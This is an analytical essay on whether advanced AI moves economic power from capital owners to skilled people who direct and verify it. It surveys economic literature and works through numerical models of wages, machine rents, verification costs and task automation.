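# Whether advanced AI shifts economic power from capital owners to the skilled people who direct it

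## The claim and how it can be tested

Income from production goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own things, such as shares, buildings, machines and land. Economists have long studied how the two groups divide this income and which of them makes the decisions. Artificial intelligence has reopened the subject because it can now do work that only people could do before, and anyone with money can buy that work. This appears to help owners, who need fewer employees, but some writers argue that it moves bargaining power from owners to the people who direct AI systems. Because these systems still make mistakes, the argument goes, people who know what to ask of them and can tell when a result is wrong become harder to do without.

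The argument, in its strongest form, begins with capital owners, who own the money, shares, data centres, AI models and other assets used in production. They can now buy AI labour, meaning work by AI systems that people would otherwise have done, either as a service or by running the systems on their own machines. Much of it comes from AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. But a firm's rivals can buy the same AI labour at the same price, so being able to afford it gives no firm an advantage. Firms still differ in skilled direction, which means using knowledge of the field to decide what AI systems should do and to judge and correct their output. This skill takes years to learn. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but cannot fully write down, so the firm loses it when the holder leaves. Leaving has become easier because a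 few people with AI agents can do what used to take a funded company. Skilled people can therefore ask for a larger share of the money and more say in decisions.

The argument depends on every one of these steps. If a few companies control the AI models, or the compute (the processing power on which AI systems run), they can raise the price of AI labour and keep the gain. If the systems stop needing correction, nobody will pay people to correct them. If millions of people learn to direct AI well, they will compete with each other. Firms may also be able to turn tacit knowledge into alienable knowledge, which can be separated from its holder and owned by someone else, as with a patent or a written procedure. If they can, the holder can no longer bargain by threatening to leave.

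### What the parties bargain over

In bargaining theory, an outside option is what a party would get by walking away from a deal. The surplus is what two parties produce together beyond what they could get in total without each other. Suppose an engineer could earn 60 elsewhere, investors could earn 100 without that engineer, and together they produce 200. The surplus is 40. Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of that surplus, and it depends largely on how hard a party is to replace. Rent here means pay or profit above the minimum needed to keep a worker or an asset in its present use. If the engineer would stay for 60 and gets 85, the rent is 25.

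*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates skilled direction into preference-setting (specifying goals and payoffs) and verification competence (the skill of evaluating output). The difference affects who gains, because owners can already set many goals themselves, while checking a tax opinion or a bridge design requires knowledge of tax or engineering. The claim therefore depends mostly on verification, plus whatever part of goal-setting requires knowledge of the field.

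Three groups of skilled people might gain. Employees work for a wage and would gain through pay, bonuses or stock. Founders sell part of their company to investors and would gain by selling less of it or keeping more of the votes. Independent professionals sell directly to clients and would gain by taking on work that used to require a firm. One group's gain can hurt another. If a founder can run a company with ten people and a set of AI agents instead of a hundred people, the founder has gained power relative to investors, but ninety people have lost a possible employer. Founders are also hard to classify as either labor or capital, because they are skilled people who own capital, and much of their gain comes as profit or higher share value.

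Economic power includes income, control over decisions (whom to hire, what to build, when to sell the company) and the ability to leave with one's skills and clients. A highly paid surgeon may have no say over the hospital's budget and no right to take patients along, while a founder on a small salary may control the board. Even excellent workers may find it hard to leave. Star programmers outproduce average ones by eight to one, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, but some jobs require so much company-specific knowledge that the people in them can't move to another firm as easily. An employee whose skill consists of knowing one firm's systems has less bargaining power than one would expect from their output.

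### Gaining on whom?

The most common confusion in this debate is between gaining on other workers and gaining on capital owners. Skilled people can do the first without the second. Take an economy with an output of 100, before and after the spread of AI:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital owners | 40 | 50 |
| Skilled workers | 30 | 32 |
| Other workers | 30 | 18 |
| Skilled workers' income for each 1.00 that other workers get | 1.00 | 1.78 |
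| Skilled workers' income for each 1.00 that capital owners get | 0.75 | 0.64 |

A study that compared only workers would find a large gain for skilled workers, whose share of all pay rose from half to 64 percent. But capital owners took 10 of the 12 units of output that other workers lost. Even if output had doubled to 200 and been divided in the same proportions as in the second column, making all three groups richer than before, capital owners' share would still have risen the most.

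The labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, falls here from 60 to 50 percent. But a falling labour share cannot refute the claim on its own either. If capital owners receive 42 percent of income, skilled workers 40 and other workers 18, the labour share drops to 58 percent even though skilled workers have nearly caught up with capital owners. Testing the claim therefore requires each group's share of income and the number of people in it, since a larger group can take a larger share while each member gets no more.

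### The input that is hardest to replace

The idea behind the claim predates AI. Galbraith (1967), an American economist, argued in *The New Industrial State* that power goes with the input of production that is "hardest to obtain or hardest to replace", or, in economists' terms, the one whose supply responds least to a higher price. He identified that input by asking whose owner could most easily get the others. Until about two centuries ago, landowners held power because they could easily find labourers and the little capital that farming needed, while a person with capital could not be sure of getting land. Then settlers opened up new land overseas, and machinery and railways needed large sums of money. Power passed to people with capital, who could now get land and labour, but having land or labour did not bring capital.

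Galbraith thought that by the middle of the twentieth century capital, too, had become easy to get. Large companies financed themselves out of their own profits. According to a later edition of the book, US businesses saved $198 billion in 1976, while individuals saved $78 billion. A company that pays for its own expansion does not have to answer to lenders. But it could not produce specialised talent for itself, so in his view power passed from capital to what he called the technostructure, the managers, engineers and other specialists whose combined knowledge runs a large firm.

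Galbraith's argument resembles the present claim without the AI, but two parts of it count against that claim. He said explicitly that power had passed to organisations, not individuals. In his account, modern industry takes quite ordinary people, trains each of them narrowly and deeply, and combines what they know, which "dispenses with the need for genius". Any one of them can leave without much harm to the organisation, which a rival could not easily rebuild. If this is also true of firms that use AI, a skilled employee who quits takes little of value with them. Galbraith also conceded in a footnote that power could shift back whenever companies wanted to invest more than the available savings and had to defer to banks again. His argument therefore depends on cheap capital, which an industry that needs very expensive data centres may not have.

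Galbraith's critics had trouble knowing what would count as proof of a shift in power. In *Man and the multitude; Galbraith discussion, part two*, a recorded discussion of these ideas, a speaker asked how anyone judges such a shift, and whether it should appear in the division of income between capital and labour. Fifty years after Galbraith's book came out, Digitopoly (2017) judged its worries about unchecked corporate power largely wrong.

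The idea that expertise had become scarcer than money returned in management writing around 2000. In *Building competitive advantage through people*, Bartlett and Ghoshal argued that companies would have to reconsider how to divide the value they create, because employees as well as shareholders now controlled a scarce resource. Martin and Moldoveanu (2003) gave the fullest version in *Capital versus talent*, published in Harvard Business Review. Their version in *Rotman Management* the same autumn gave three reasons why talent was winning. Capital is abundant and "totally generic", since one dollar is much like another. Skill had become the asset that decided success. Business had also grown so complicated that investors needed experts to run their companies and other experts to monitor them.

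Their cases illustrate bargaining power. In 1978 the film-maker George Lucas got Paramount to agree to an even split of the profits on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, before overheads and distribution costs. In 1991 Warren Buffett, as chairman of the investment bank Salomon, cut the planned bonuses of its managing directors by $110 million. The money went to shareholders, and many of the best bankers then left. Chief executives of large American companies earned a third less per dollar of company profit in 1980 than in 1960, but the figure doubled in the next ten years and quadrupled in the ten after that. The fall before 1980 is a problem for Galbraith, who saw managers taking control from shareholders in those years. Either they had power and did not turn it into income, or they had less power than he thought.

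Martin and Moldoveanu wrote that "generic human assets", meaning ordinary workers, would be the big losers. They also saw how owners could fight back. In their view, the best businesses for capital use fairly ordinary staff to build company property, such as brands, patents and customer relationships, and can then run without stars. They expected talented people to notice that their employers were paying them to create something "alienable", meaning separable from themselves, and to demand royalties before they started. By 2014 Martin had changed his forecast. In *The Rise (and Likely Fall) of the Talent Economy*, Martin (2014) wrote about how to rein in a system that enriched executives and financiers at everyone else's expense.

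### Who says this about AI

The argument about AI appears to have no single author. Its parts come from people who write about different groups and mostly do not cite each other.

Writers on start-ups come closest to naming capital owners as the losers. Budd (2026) observes that investors used to supply speed, talent and time in return for ownership and influence. That exchange looks worse for a small team that can reach its first million in revenue with a credit card and some AI. In *How AI is fundamentally changing the operational needs of startups* (2025), the World Economic Forum similarly asks why a company that already has a few hundred thousand in revenue would give away 20 percent of itself for $3 million to $5 million. McGrath, in *Is the AI Era the Beginning of The End of VC*, adds that control matters too, since many of these founders do not want an investor on the board. These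 arguments concern venture capital, which is a small part of capital, and a founder who owes less to investors may be paying more to the company that supplies the AI.

The claim is less fully stated for independent professionals. *On the hiring line* (Seth's Blog, 2026) describes a line between people who hire and people who hope to be hired, and urges readers to cross it because hiring an AI has never been easier. The post also describes good jobs as increasingly difficult to find, which does not suggest that employees are in a strong position.

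The best-known text on employees is *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an essay by the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They split decisions into prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, and judgement, which assigns values to them. AI supplies prediction cheaply, so it narrows the gap between workers who differ mainly in how well they predict. In a study of call-centre staff, productivity rose 14 percent on average and 34 percent among novices. AI widens the gap when workers differ in judgement. The corrected essay supports this with a study of a university debating competition, in which generative AI made abler debaters 12 percent more likely to win and did little for the rest. That study replaced one in which MIT has said it has no confidence. The economists conclude that "the distribution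 of judgment will increasingly determine the distribution of wealth and power".

That sentence seems to make the whole claim only if read quickly, because the essay compares skilled workers with less skilled ones, and regions that have many skilled people with regions that have few. It does not include capital owners in either comparison, and a debating contest has no investors. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, a few corporations or nations monopolise access to the AI, and with it wealth and power.

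Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise calls human judgement the ultimate scarce resource, by which he means choosing the problem, asking the right question and knowing when the machine is wrong. He describes four possible futures, depending on whether AI works alone or only advises, and whether it has basic or expert knowledge. Experts gain a lot only if AI works alone with basic knowledge and they use it in place of junior staff. If it advises with basic knowledge, novices get most of the benefit. If it advises with expert knowledge, the experts' lead over novices collapses, and if it works alone with expert knowledge, it starts to replace the experts too. The claim therefore depends heavily on AI staying at the basic level, where Garicano placed most generative AI in September 2025.

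*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains the same tension. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) It argues that as agents take on longer and riskier tasks, checking their work becomes the scarce resource, which favours people who can check. But it also argues that agents are acquiring the judgement that earlier economic models reserved for humans. The MIT economist David Autor thinks AI could also threaten experts' position by letting a wider set of workers do some of the work now limited to doctors, lawyers and software engineers.

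Others, including L Rudolf L in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, expect capital owners to gain. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) leaves both outcomes open, since agents that manage whole business processes could move national income from labour to capital, while cheap agents could let start-ups do without much of the staff they once needed. In October 2026 the European Central Bank's chief economist said that AI was limiting workers' bargaining power over wages (iTnews, *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power*, 2026). The remark was about workers in general, so skilled workers could still be an exception.

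We can learn little about the claim from the pay of leading AI researchers, because they build AI and the claim is about the far larger number of people who direct it. Their pay is still often cited as proof that talent is beating capital. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes talent as the new bottleneck now that compute is more abundant, and Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the top researchers earn over ten times what most of their colleagues do.

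### Four tests

The first test is to work out in theory who keeps the surplus when people and AI work together. A formal model can show whether skilled people keep it simply by being necessary, or whether they must also be scarce, able to leave, and dealing with owners who compete for them. If the claim fails even under assumptions that favour it, empirical evidence matters little.

The next question is whether AI needs skilled direction, how much, and for how long. Even rare errors may create considerable demand for experts if only an expert would notice them and someone is willing to pay for the checking, whereas frequent errors that any user can spot create little.

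The third test is whether firms can copy the skill by recording it, training AI systems on it, or spreading it among cheaper staff. If they can, skilled people could earn no economic rent even when the skill is indispensable, because owners could get it elsewhere.

The last things to check are the results in pay, ownership and national income. Pay data can show whether skilled people are gaining on other workers, which is necessary for the claim but doesn't prove it. Data on ownership and voting rights show whether founders keep more of their companies and whether employees get any control. National income accounts show how much income goes to capital owners, including those who own the compute, but they count much of what founders gain as profit. The claim holds in full only if skilled people gain on capital owners as well as on other workers, and keep that gain after competitors and employers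 have had time to respond.

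## Who keeps the gain when people and AI work together

A person can be necessary for getting the best work out of AI and still receive little of what that work earns. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) worked out how income is divided in a simple model economy where people and machines solve problems. A "machine" is enough compute to run one AI system for as long as one person works. Only solved problems have value, and each is worth 1. Because the knowledge involved is tacit, nobody can tell whether a person or machine can solve a given problem until they try, and each attempt takes one unit of time whether or not it succeeds. It is therefore profitable to let machines try every problem first and pass only their failures to a person.

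### One person and five machines

Suppose a machine solves 80 of every 100 problems, and a person working alone would solve 50. Their abilities only partly overlap, so she can solve 12 of the 20 problems the machine can't, and together they solve 92. Each machine hands her a fifth of its problems, so five machines working at her speed keep her fully busy. In the time she spends on one problem, the team takes on five and solves 4.6 of them on average.

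The machine owners' share of the 4.6 depends on what their machines could earn elsewhere. If there are more machines than people can supervise, some must work alone, and each of those produces 0.8. Competition then sets the rent of every machine at 0.8, since no owner would accept less from a team and no team needs to pay more. Renting five machines costs 4.0, which leaves 0.6 for the person. She would have made 0.5 alone, so she keeps the entire 0.1 surplus from working with the machines.

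The same steps give a general formula for the supervisor's wage. If a machine solves a share *s* of problems alone and the team solves a share *t*, one person can supervise 1/(1 − *s*) machines, and each machine leaves her *t* − *s* after rent. Her wage is therefore (*t* − *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is the chance that she solves a problem the AI has failed to solve. Here it is 0.12/0.20, or 0.6.

If compute is scarce, with fewer than five machines for each person, some people have to work alone and earn 0.5, so a team doesn't have to pay anyone more than that. The owners of the team's five machines collect the other 4.1, or 0.82 per machine.

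| | Compute abundant | Compute scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the team | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Owners of the five machines | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| The person | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The person's share of output | 13% | 11% |

So she can take the whole surplus and still receive only 13 percent of output. The supply of compute determines who gets the surplus, but the surplus is a small part of output because the machines do almost as well without her. Even if she could solve all 20 of the machine's failures, she would earn 1.0 out of a team output of 5.0. As long as the rent on the machines equals what they would produce alone, her share of output cannot exceed their failure rate.

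In this model, she earns the same whether she is an employee or a founder. If she starts her own firm and rents five machines, she pays 4.0 and keeps 0.6, which is what an employer would have offered her. This is because the model assumes that firms compete until they make no profit and that starting one costs nothing. A founder with a brand or loyal customers could earn more, but the extra income would come from owning those assets.

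Some of the other assumptions matter less. Ide and Talamàs show that people can also benefit when they try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to the machines, although the wage in this example would be only 0.52. They also consider teams that can combine a machine's unfinished attempt with what the person knows. If that solved half of the 8 problems that neither can solve alone, her wage would rise to 0.8 and her share of output to 17 percent.

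The worker's share of the whole economy's income is smaller than her share of the team's output, because owners also collect rent on the machines that work alone. With ten machines per person, the owners collect 8.0 and she gets 0.6, or 7 percent of the total. With only two machines per person, compute is scarce and she gets 0.5, but that is 23 percent of a much smaller total. When machines are abundant, workers take the surplus, but capital owners also have more machines to collect rent on.

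Wages and the labour share can also move in opposite directions in quite different models. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises the wage but lowers the labour share, because output rises faster than the wage. The wage falls only if AI can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest.

### Abundant compared with what?

Compute is "abundant" when there are more machines than people can supervise. It can still be expensive. In the example, a machine rents for 0.8, which is more than the person earns. Ide and Talamàs treat abundance as the natural case because they see human time as the bottleneck. Judging whether compute is actually abundant in this sense requires evidence on what its owners receive.

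Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, distinguishes compute that is abundant relative to human time from a much stronger possibility, compute that is abundant relative to opportunities, meaning problems worth solving. As long as there are more opportunities than machines, an extra machine has work to do and earns a rent. Once machines outnumber opportunities, some sit idle and the rent falls to zero.

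If the machines were free, the person who directs them would not collect the 4.0 that used to go to their owners, because anyone with a problem to solve could put a free machine on it and expect 0.8 without her. Opportunities would then be the scarce resource, so most of the income would presumably go to whoever controls the customers, the projects or the land. If the AI works alone, Garicano expects people with no more knowledge than the AI has to stop working.

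Abundant machines also do little for her unless their owners compete. A single owner of all the machines could charge teams 0.82 for each one, however many there were, and she would be back to 0.5. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines a monopolist that sells AI at a markup over its cost. In this model, AI competes with some workers and makes the work of others more valuable. Taxing the wages of those who gain can protect those who would lose and still leave workers as a whole better off, but only if AI's productivity grows proportionally faster than the markup. Otherwise the monopolist takes the gain. Capping the price of AI would restore the competitive result.

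### Errors that nobody notices

The least realistic assumption in the example may be that the machine's failures are visible. The person receives only the problems the machine has failed to solve, so she spends no time looking for its failures. Current AI systems often give wrong answers that look much like right ones, so somebody has to check their output.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as taking more effort the deeper it goes. Obvious errors take little effort to find, while subtler ones may require redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. In the example, if she has to check every answer and each check takes just 4 percent of the time needed to solve a problem, she can supervise only about 4.2 machines and her wage falls to 0.5. If each check takes any longer, she does better working alone.

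But hidden errors also make an unsupervised machine worth less, which strongly favours her. Suppose each wrong answer that gets through does damage worth 2. A machine working alone solves 80 problems in 100, but the damage from the other 20 cuts its value from 0.8 to 0.4 per problem, and its rent falls to 0.4 too. If spotting errors takes her no time, she pays 2.0 for five machines and keeps 2.6, more than half of the output. Even if each check takes a quarter of the time needed to solve a problem, she earns about 1.16, more than twice what she would make alone.

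These numbers give the best theoretical case for the claim that skilled people who direct AI gain economic power relative to capital owners. The case requires that errors are expensive, that a skilled person can catch them, and that the machine's owner or user pays for the damage. If someone else pays, the machine still earns its owner 0.8 without supervision, and nobody has a reason to pay the skilled person more.

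*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also concludes that companies will hire experts to check AI output where failure is expensive for the company itself, because of legal liability or strict regulation, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Checking is much harder to pay for in fields such as corporate strategy, where a mistake may take years to show. Even where companies hire experts, there are too few to check everything, so the experts check samples.

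The same work suggests that top experts may cluster in a few firms with enough money to guarantee the results, which would limit what the experts gain. A client who wants compensation when something goes wrong needs a firm that can afford to pay it, and an expert who leaves such a firm loses its guarantee. Capital would then be hard to replace because it backs the guarantee, apart from any role it has in providing compute.

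### Which people gain

Everyone in the example has the same abilities, so it cannot show how experts fare compared with novices. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) let people differ in knowledge, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of problems a person can solve. Someone with more knowledge can solve everything that someone with less can. People with less knowledge do the routine work and ask someone who knows more when they get stuck. Each request takes some of the helper's time.

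The AI systems added to this model economy all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do routine work by itself and also give advice, while advisory AI can only help a person who is already working on a problem. Compute is again abundant relative to human time, but not relative to opportunities.

The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations for one case plotted in the paper. In this case, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, each request for help takes half a unit of time, and the AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems.

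| | Before AI | Autonomous AI | Advisory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Wage of a person who knows as much as the AI | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| Rent of one machine | – | 0.43 | 0 |

Autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable people because it gives them cheap assistants. The top expert can support about 3.5 machines, which solve every problem they face with her help. She pays about 1.5 in rent for the machines and keeps 2.0. The least knowledgeable people compete with machines for routine work and get worse help, because the best helpers have moved to supervising AI.

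Advisory AI has the opposite effect from autonomous AI. It gives novices free help with problems they could not solve alone, and it cannot take their jobs. It does no routine work for experts, so they gain nothing from it directly, and it competes with them in giving advice. The top expert loses slightly in this case, though experts can gain in others. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because some compute goes unused when AI can only advise.

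The bottom row matters most for whether workers gain relative to capital owners. Advisory AI earns its owners nothing, because it can produce only by helping people and there is more of it than people can use. This is the best outcome here for workers relative to owners, and novices benefit most. Experts gain most with autonomous AI, which also earns rent for its owners. Autonomous AI raises total wages by about 10 percent, from 0.69 to 0.76 per person. But if there are five machines for each person, the machines' owners receive 2.1 per person, or nearly three quarters of all income.

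The model cannot show experts taking income from capital owners, because it has no capital before AI arrives and the owners therefore start with no income. Most real systems also fall between the two kinds of AI. Ide and Talamàs give the example of legal software that reviews documents and analyses contracts but cannot argue a case in court.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable workers gain from autonomous AI only while they can solve problems that it can't. Everyone has a job because the model assumes there are always more opportunities than people and machines to pursue them. When they drop this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

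A person who knows exactly as much as autonomous AI earns what it costs to rent a machine. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same result in a model where firms bid for workers with several kinds of ability. Hiring someone with the AI's capabilities saves a firm the cost of one machine, so no firm will pay more than that. People with a different mix of strengths can earn more than a machine's rent, even if they are weaker than AI in one respect.

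### Bargaining with one employer

With many firms and many workers, competition sets wages and nobody has to negotiate. But employers and employees often have reasons to stay together. A firm may need months to replace a specialist, and the specialist may know things that are worth more to that firm than to any other. Both would then accept any wage within a certain range, so they have to bargain over which one.

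In the usual benchmark, each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus. Suppose a worker and a firm produce 10 together, but the firm would make 6 without her and she would make 2 without the firm. The surplus is 2, so she gets 3 and the firm gets 7. If AI then raises their joint output to 30, her pay depends on how well the firm could now do with a replacement, which might be another person, an AI system or a cheaper employee using one.

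| | Joint output | Firm's outside option | Her outside option | Surplus | Her pay | Firm's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| With AI, easy to replace | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| With AI, hard to replace | 30 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| With AI, hard to replace and can earn 10 alone | 30 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 16 |

Output with AI is the same in all three cases, but her pay ranges from 2 to 14, depending mainly on how easily the firm can replace her. If a replacement would leave the firm with 28, her pay falls by a third, to 2, even though she and the firm produce three times as much as before. If a replacement would leave it with only 12, her pay more than triples. It rises further, to 14, if AI also lets her earn 10 on her own.

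In the benchmark, the worker's pay equals (joint output + her outside option − the firm's outside option) / 2. AI therefore raises her pay only if it adds more to joint output and her outside option combined than to the firm's outside option. An AI system that makes her much more productive may raise a potential replacement's productivity just as much, which would improve the firm's outside option too.

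A large raise is also weaker evidence of a shift in power than it seems. When her pay rises from 3 to 10, her share of output rises only from 30 to 33 percent, because the firm's income also rises, from 7 to 20. With her outside option still at 2, her share would fall below 30 percent if the firm could keep more than 14 after hiring a replacement. Her share rises substantially only in the last row, where she is hard to replace and can also do well without the firm. How hard she is to replace depends largely on whether the firm can copy what she knows.

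For the team with five machines, the same rule gives a wage of 0.55, halfway between the results for scarce and abundant compute. The two approaches divide the surplus of 0.1 differently, but in both, the outside options of 4.0 and 0.5 determine almost everything else.

In the long run, the price of compute could limit pay. The economist Restrepo studies an economy in which AI can do all the relevant work and the supply of compute keeps growing. Wages there converge to the value of the compute needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of income goes to zero. In the second row of the bargaining table, if compute costing 2 could do the worker's job equally well, the firm would have 28 left without her and would never pay her more than 2. Expensive compute therefore protects the pay of someone whom AI can replace in this way, even though a shortage of compute meant that the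 person supervising five machines lost the surplus.

The bargaining model assumes that both sides know all the numbers, that either can leave at no cost, and that they split the surplus equally. Equal division is a convention, and another rule can change the result a great deal. If they divided the surplus in proportion to their outside options, she would get about 4.3 instead of 10 in the third row. In the second row there is no surplus to divide, so no rule would help her.

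She also bargains alone in the model. A firm that can easily replace any one engineer may be unable to replace a whole team at once, so people who can credibly threaten to leave together may each get much more than they could alone.

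## How better AI changes the value of human direction

The examples so far held the AI's ability constant. Better AI changes both what a skilled person adds and how easily a firm can replace her.

### When only one task is left

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that counting the tasks AI could take over exaggerates the loss to a job when the value of each task depends on how well the others are done. Under this common method, a job looks three-quarters gone if AI could do three of its four tasks. Their model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them, because one bad part can ruin a product however good the rest is. The paper's name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

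Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, models a worker who divides *h* hours among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, *a*. A machine can do any task at a fixed quality θ for a rent of *r*. If machines do *k* of the tasks, the worker spreads all *h* hours over the rest, and output is θᵏ × [*ah*/(*n* − *k*)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

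Suppose a worker has four hours for four tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. Her productivity is 1, so the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. If she does all four tasks herself, she spends an hour on each and output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines of quality 1 take over three tasks, they do them no better than she did, but she can spend all four hours on the last one, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. If a fourth machine of the same quality then replaces her, output falls back to 1. Even a machine that does one task worse than she did raises output if its quality is above 0.42, because she can spend more time on the other three.

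Better machines change these results as follows, leaving rent aside:

| Machine quality | Output of the person and three machines | Output of four machines | What the person adds | Her addition as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 | 25% |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 | 0% |

Better machines make her more valuable up to a quality of 3, because they multiply the effect of her own work. At 4, a machine does her task as well as she can in four hours, so she adds nothing. The share of output she adds falls with each improvement in quality. Even if the firm paid her everything she adds, her pay would rise from 3 to 27 between the first and third rows, while the amount left for the owners of the firm and its machines would rise from 1 to 81.

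At a machine quality of 3, the firm makes 108 with the worker and could make 81 with a fourth machine in her place, so she adds only 27. If no machine could do her task, the firm would lose the whole 108 without her or someone with the same skill. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on pay becomes hard to predict once full automation is credible.

Firms have the most reason to automate a worker's last remaining task. Imas imagines a firm that can spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 others, the firm still needs her, but if this is the only one left, automating it saves her entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight interdependent tasks. Firms likewise have more reason to automate a skilled person's job as it shrinks to checking AI output.

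Automation can also come in jumps. In the four-task example, suppose machines of quality 1 rent for 1.4 each. Using one leaves 0.97 after rent, which is less than the worker makes by hand, but using two leaves 1.2, so the firm would go straight from none to two. Gans and Goldfarb find that such jumps can happen even when machines improve steadily, so a long period without automation does not show that a job is safe.

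*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Someone who checks results in the middle of an otherwise automated sequence may therefore be more exposed to automation than someone who approves them at the end.

The number of people who keep such jobs depends on how much customers buy. In another of Imas's examples, ten workers each make one calculator a day. Better tools then let each make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, one worker can supply them all. The other nine know how to do her job, so she is easy to replace even though she is more productive. If lower prices increase sales more than tenfold, the firm needs more than ten workers and must compete for them.

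The value of human direction also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining unusual cases and client problems demand more expertise, so fewer people qualify, and wages can rise while employment falls. When technology takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify and wages can fall. Firms may also redraw the job. A hospital whose AI reads scans could ask one clinician to advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could give the oversight to a separate specialist, so any gains may go to someone other than the radiologist who used to read the scans.

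### Which problems the AI learns to solve

Ide and Talamàs model how progress in AI changes the wage of a person who supervises problem-solving machines. In the model, knowledge has two dimensions, and solving a problem takes enough of both. AI is ahead of people in its strong dimension and behind them in its weak one. They again assume that compute is abundant.

In the earlier example, the AI failed on 20 of every 100 problems. The person's wage was 0.6 because she could solve 12 of those, and she wasted her time on the other 8. Her wage rises if the AI learns to solve some of the 8, because she wastes less time, but falls if it learns to solve some of the 12.

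Proposition 1 covers teams in which the person and the AI cannot combine their knowledge, so one of them has to solve each problem alone. Progress in the AI's strong dimension always raises the person's wage, because it only takes away problems she would have failed to solve. Progress in its weak dimension also takes away problems she could have solved, so it raises her wage if and only if it removes a larger fraction of the problems that neither could solve than of the problems that only she could solve.

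| What the AI learns to solve | Problems it still fails on, per 100 | Of those, problems she solves | Her wage | Her share of the team's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 13.0% |
| Strong dimension: 2 that neither could solve | 18 | 12 | 0.67 | 12.8% |
| Weak dimension: 4 that neither could solve, 3 that only she could | 13 | 9 | 0.69 | 9.4% |
| Weak dimension: 2 that neither could solve, 5 that only she could | 13 | 7 | 0.54 | 7.4% |

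Her share of output equals the number of problems that only she can solve divided by the number that the team solves. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, progress never increases the first number and always increases the second. Her share therefore falls with every improvement, including those that raise her wage.

Proposition 2 deals with perfect integration, where the team can fully combine the AI's knowledge in its strong dimension with the person's knowledge in the other. Suppose this lets them solve 5 of the 8 problems that neither could solve alone. Her wage then starts at 17/20, or 0.85. Progress in the AI's strong dimension still raises her wage, but progress in its weak dimension now always lowers it, because every problem the AI learns to solve alone is one it used to solve with her help. If it learns to solve 3 of her 12 problems and 4 of the 5 joint ones, she can help with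 only 10 of the remaining 13, and her wage falls to 0.77.

With imperfect integration, the effect on her wage is a weighted average of the two cases. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that AI tools tend to either succeed or fail, without producing useful partial progress. That would put current systems closer to Proposition 1.

In this model, integration also lets her gain on capital owners, but only when progress in AI creates more work that needs her. When the AI improves in its strong dimension, it can help solve some problems that the whole team couldn't solve before, though it still needs her help. If there are enough of these compared with the problems the AI learns to solve alone, her share of output rises along with her wage.

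The same distinction applies to experiments that compare people using AI with AI alone. Ide and Talamàs cite one with more than five hundred professionals and thirteen AI models, in which the gap between the two narrowed as the models got larger. They point out that a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower wage. In the third row of the table, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 9 while the wage rises from 0.60 to 0.69. But a narrower gap does mean that the person's share of the team's output falls, unless the team has become worse at solving problems.

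All these shares assume that every solved problem sells for the same price. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that falling prices could help workers, because money goes to the steps in production that are still expensive. Machines have replaced most farm labour, and a pound of corn now costs about 10 cents at the farm. A one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, mostly because of transport, processing, packaging and retailing, which still involve a lot of human work.

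This reverses the result in the first row of the table. Suppose competition cuts the price of problems that AI can solve alone from 1 to 0.1, while the 12 that only she can solve still sell for 1. The AI's 80 problems bring in 8 and hers bring in 12, so she accounts for 60 percent of the team's revenue instead of 13. She gains this much only if customers can tell the two kinds of problem apart and AI is far cheaper than people. AI Frontiers warns that AI that is only slightly better than people could take their jobs without lowering prices much. The examples of remaining bottlenecks are also mostly jobs such as nursing, stocking shelves and repairing trucks. Falling prices help people who direct AI only if directing it remains one of the expensive steps.

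### When AI can direct itself

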